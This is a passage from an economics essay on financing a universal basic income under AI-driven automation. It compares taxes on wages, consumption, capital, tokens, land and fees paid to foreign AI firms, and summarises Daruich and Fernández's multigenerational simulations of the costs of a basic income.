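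A government could also replace the lost spending, as the Automation Commission recommended in 1966. Sales and profits would recover, but the firms would still automate just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs on the necessary scale have not happened. They say the telltale sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology normally raises profits.

### Taxes when wages shrink

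The layoff trap model funds basic income from general revenue without specifying who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues examine that question. In their framework, production needs both thinking, which people or AI can supply, and physical capital, including computer chips and robots. What a government can tax depends on whether any essential task still requires a person.

If AI cannot do some essential tasks, those tasks become the bottleneck. As AI grows cheap and plentiful, workers move to them, and their pay rises because other production depends on their work. Labour's share of income settles at a constant level, and wages remain worth taxing. If AI can do every essential task, the machines that run it become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other capital.

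In that second case, a tax on capital income could easily cover a basic income on paper. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of today's national output. If all income came from capital, a tax of about 10 percent on it would be enough, though the government would also have to replace the wage taxes that now fund much of its other spending. If output doubled, a tax of about 5 percent would cover the same payment, but the payment would be worth half as much relative to average income.

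Another proposal is universal basic capital, which gives everyone company shares that they cannot sell. This can produce the same incomes as a capital tax that pays for a basic income. But the tax leaves ownership unchanged, and the owners have reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

Land and energy are easier to tax because land cannot move and power companies already meter electricity. But natural resources account for less than 5 percent of national income, and even if the American government took all of that, it could pay each adult only about $6,000 a year.

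In a 2026 primer on public finance in the age of AI, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling. A steady tax on spending does not discourage owners from building machines, because they pay the same rate whether they spend their profits now or later. Growiec and colleagues agree that this could work during the transition but note that poorer people usually pay a larger share of their income in such taxes.

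The earlier example of the village whose machines belong to an absent owner shows another limit. Suppose the villagers have $90,000 of earnings left and save nothing, and the village takes 40 percent of everything they spend. The tax raises $60,000, enough to give each of the five $12,000. But they also pay the tax when they spend the grant, so it buys each of them only $7,200 worth of goods, the same as a 40 percent tax on the remaining earnings would have provided. If the owner lived in the village and spent the profits there, the same tax would pay for a grant that bought $12,000 worth.

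Korinek and Lockwood see a further problem if AI becomes able to run most of the economy. AI systems might then use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI, and a consumption tax would not cover that output. They think governments would then have to tax capital directly. They also like the idea of spreading shares in AI companies widely beforehand, partly as insurance, since no one knows how far AI will advance.

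### Profits booked abroad

Foreign ownership of AI is a serious problem for countries that import it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country with Britain in mind. A British firm that uses an American model typically pays a fee to the provider's Irish subsidiary or its American parent. The firm deducts the fee as a cost, so the money leaves Britain before British corporation tax can reach it. Britain can tax robots in a British warehouse, but competition keeps the return on them low. The lasting surplus is the mark-up, or rent, that the AI company charges because few others can offer a comparable model.

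Wossnig finds that taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens largely miss this rent. A government can instead tax it with a levy on AI companies' revenue from customers in the country, or with a withholding tax on fees paid abroad. In the main simulations the rent is about an eighth of national output, which for Britain today would be about £375 billion. A 30 percent withholding tax would then raise about £2,000 a year per adult, which is useful but not enough to live on. Tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30 percent, and the AI companies might raise their prices in response.

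The size of the rent is an assumption. The leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026, and Wossnig describes the rent as something investors are betting on. But Growiec and colleagues expect that in the long run AI software will become so plentiful that its share of income falls to almost nothing, and owners of hardware will collect the gains. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether a few companies can keep charging more than their costs. A government unsure of the answer has a reason to tax both the rent and the income from hardware.

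Neither forecast is encouraging for the token taxes that Alex Bores and others have proposed. Wossnig also reports practical objections from the commentator Dave Friedman. AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have been falling roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a tax fixed at a tenth of today's price would be twenty times the token's price a year later, while a tax proportional to the price would soon raise little per token. Taxing only domestic providers would also help their foreign competitors.

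| Tax on | If machines do nearly all the work | If the owners are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Raises less and less | Misses their income |
| Consumption | Works while people use most of the output | Reaches only what they spend in the country |
| Capital income | Applies to nearly all income | Loses profits and capital that move |
| AI services, by the token | Useful at first, then fades as AI gets cheap | Largely misses the rent |
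| Land and energy | Starts from a small base | Still works, since land cannot leave |
| Fees paid to foreign AI companies | Depends on how much they can charge | Reaches the rent, within treaty limits |

A country that is home to the AI companies has almost the reverse problem. The rent stays there but belongs to a few people, whom ordinary progressive taxes or wealth taxes can reach. In Wossnig's simulations, a basic income financed by a 30 percent income tax barely reduced inequality of wealth. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same to 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A 2 percent wealth tax cut it to 0.15, though Wossnig treats that reduction as an upper bound because the simulated tax transfers shares to the state without affecting their price. When the government promised a universal income but levied only a 15 percent income tax,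 its debt grew without limit.

### The long-run costs in Daruich and Fernández

Taxes also affect how much people work, save and spend on their children's education. Cash trials that last three years and leave taxes unchanged cannot measure these effects. Daruich and Fernández (2024) simulated them over several generations of American families in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*. People in their model choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and how much to invest in their children's skills. The government then starts paying every adult $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, equivalent to $1,000 a month in 2020, and raises taxes on labour to cover the cost.

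The average tax on an extra dollar of earnings rises from about a third to about two-thirds. People work 21 percent fewer hours in the long run and save less, so capital falls by 26 percent. Parents invest less in their children's skills, and output falls by almost 20 percent. As the tax base shrinks, the government has to raise rates again to pay for the same basic income.

In the published appendix, the average loss for adults alive at the start is equivalent to a 5.9 percent fall in consumption. For people born in the long run, the loss is 21.9 percent. Inequality of income after tax falls by half, which benefits the poor, but in the model the damage to everyone's income outweighs that benefit.

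Daruich and Fernández tested what caused the losses by holding parts of their model constant. In their 2022 revision, when they held the country's capital and the interest rate constant, adults gained 2.4 percent and the long-run loss shrank from 22.3 to 4.2 percent. When they held children's skills constant instead, the long-run loss was 12.6 percent. The results also depend on how readily people change their working hours. With a weaker response, which other economists often assume, adults lost 2.1 percent and later generations 11.7 percent.

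How the government raises the money matters even more. When Daruich and Fernández paid for the basic income with a consumption tax, adults gained 1.6 percent and later generations 7.2 percent. They do not attribute these gains to the basic income, because replacing labour taxes with consumption taxes would have helped later generations even without one. That is reasonable, but it also means that the large losses in the main case come from combining a basic income with labour taxes.

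### Their automation scenario

Daruich and Fernández also tested whether automation would change their conclusion. In a 2021 version of the paper, with a smaller payment of $11,000 per household, they raised the share of working people who would lose their jobs over about thirty years from 3.3 percent to as much as 30 percent. At 30 percent, the gain to people who were already adults rose from 1.0 to 2.3 percent, while the loss to people born in the long run grew from 9.1 to 13.1 percent.

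Adults gained more because they had already chosen their education and had little time to save against the new risk. Later generations could prepare, but they inherited an economy with less capital and paid higher taxes. Daruich and Fernández concluded that a basic income might be a useful temporary measure for older workers. In the 2022 revision, with the larger payment, both groups lost on average at every level of risk, though adults lost less when more jobs disappeared.

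Daruich and Fernández test the effects of a riskier labour market, and their results are of little use for understanding an economy that hardly needs workers. They acknowledge that their model is "not designed to understand automation". Labour earns two-thirds of national income in the model however many jobs disappear. People who lose their jobs stop competing for work, so the remaining workers become scarcer and their wages rise. With 30 percent of jobs destroyed and no basic income, the wage rate for workers without a college degree was 16 percent higher in the long run. Machines that could do everyone's job would instead lower wages.

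### When the models favour a basic income

Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström, whose 2024 paper Growiec and colleagues cite, think some form of basic income may become necessary if machines take over all or nearly all work. This is compatible with Daruich and Fernández's findings, because the harm from people working less depends on how much their work contributes. Suppose a basic income cuts working hours by 21 percent while the stock of machines stays the same. Output falls by about 15 percent if labour earns two-thirds of national income, about 7 percent if it earns 30 percent, and about 1 percent if it earns 5 percent. These figures use the same kind of production formula as Daruich and Fernández, but vary labour's share.

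A low labour share removes most of that cost but makes investment more important. When a shortage of machines is what limits output, a tax that discourages people from building them slows the growth meant to fund the basic income. Daruich and Fernández's exercise with constant capital suggests how large this effect can be. A consumption tax avoids much of it, and funding the income from shares the public already owns might do the same.

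The models therefore favour a permanent basic income when several conditions hold together:

- no essential task still needs people, so wages no longer provide most families with a living;
- the money comes from consumption, rents or publicly owned capital, and not mainly from wages or new investment;
- the government can reach the owners' income even if they live abroad;
- the payment rises as the economy grows.

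The case for a basic income is weaker if essential tasks still need people. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, wages then eventually recover, so a permanent payment to everyone would continue after the problem had ended. If labour taxes funded the payment, it could also do the damage that Daruich and Fernández describe. Displaced workers would still need help until wages recovered, but wage insurance or unemployment benefits could provide it at a lower tax rate.

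The hardest period for a government would be the years when it could not tell which of these economies it was in. Many people might already have lost their jobs while most tax revenue still came from wages. A consumption tax could then begin to shift the tax burden away from wages, but a country that imported its AI would also need a way to tax the fees it paid to foreign suppliers.
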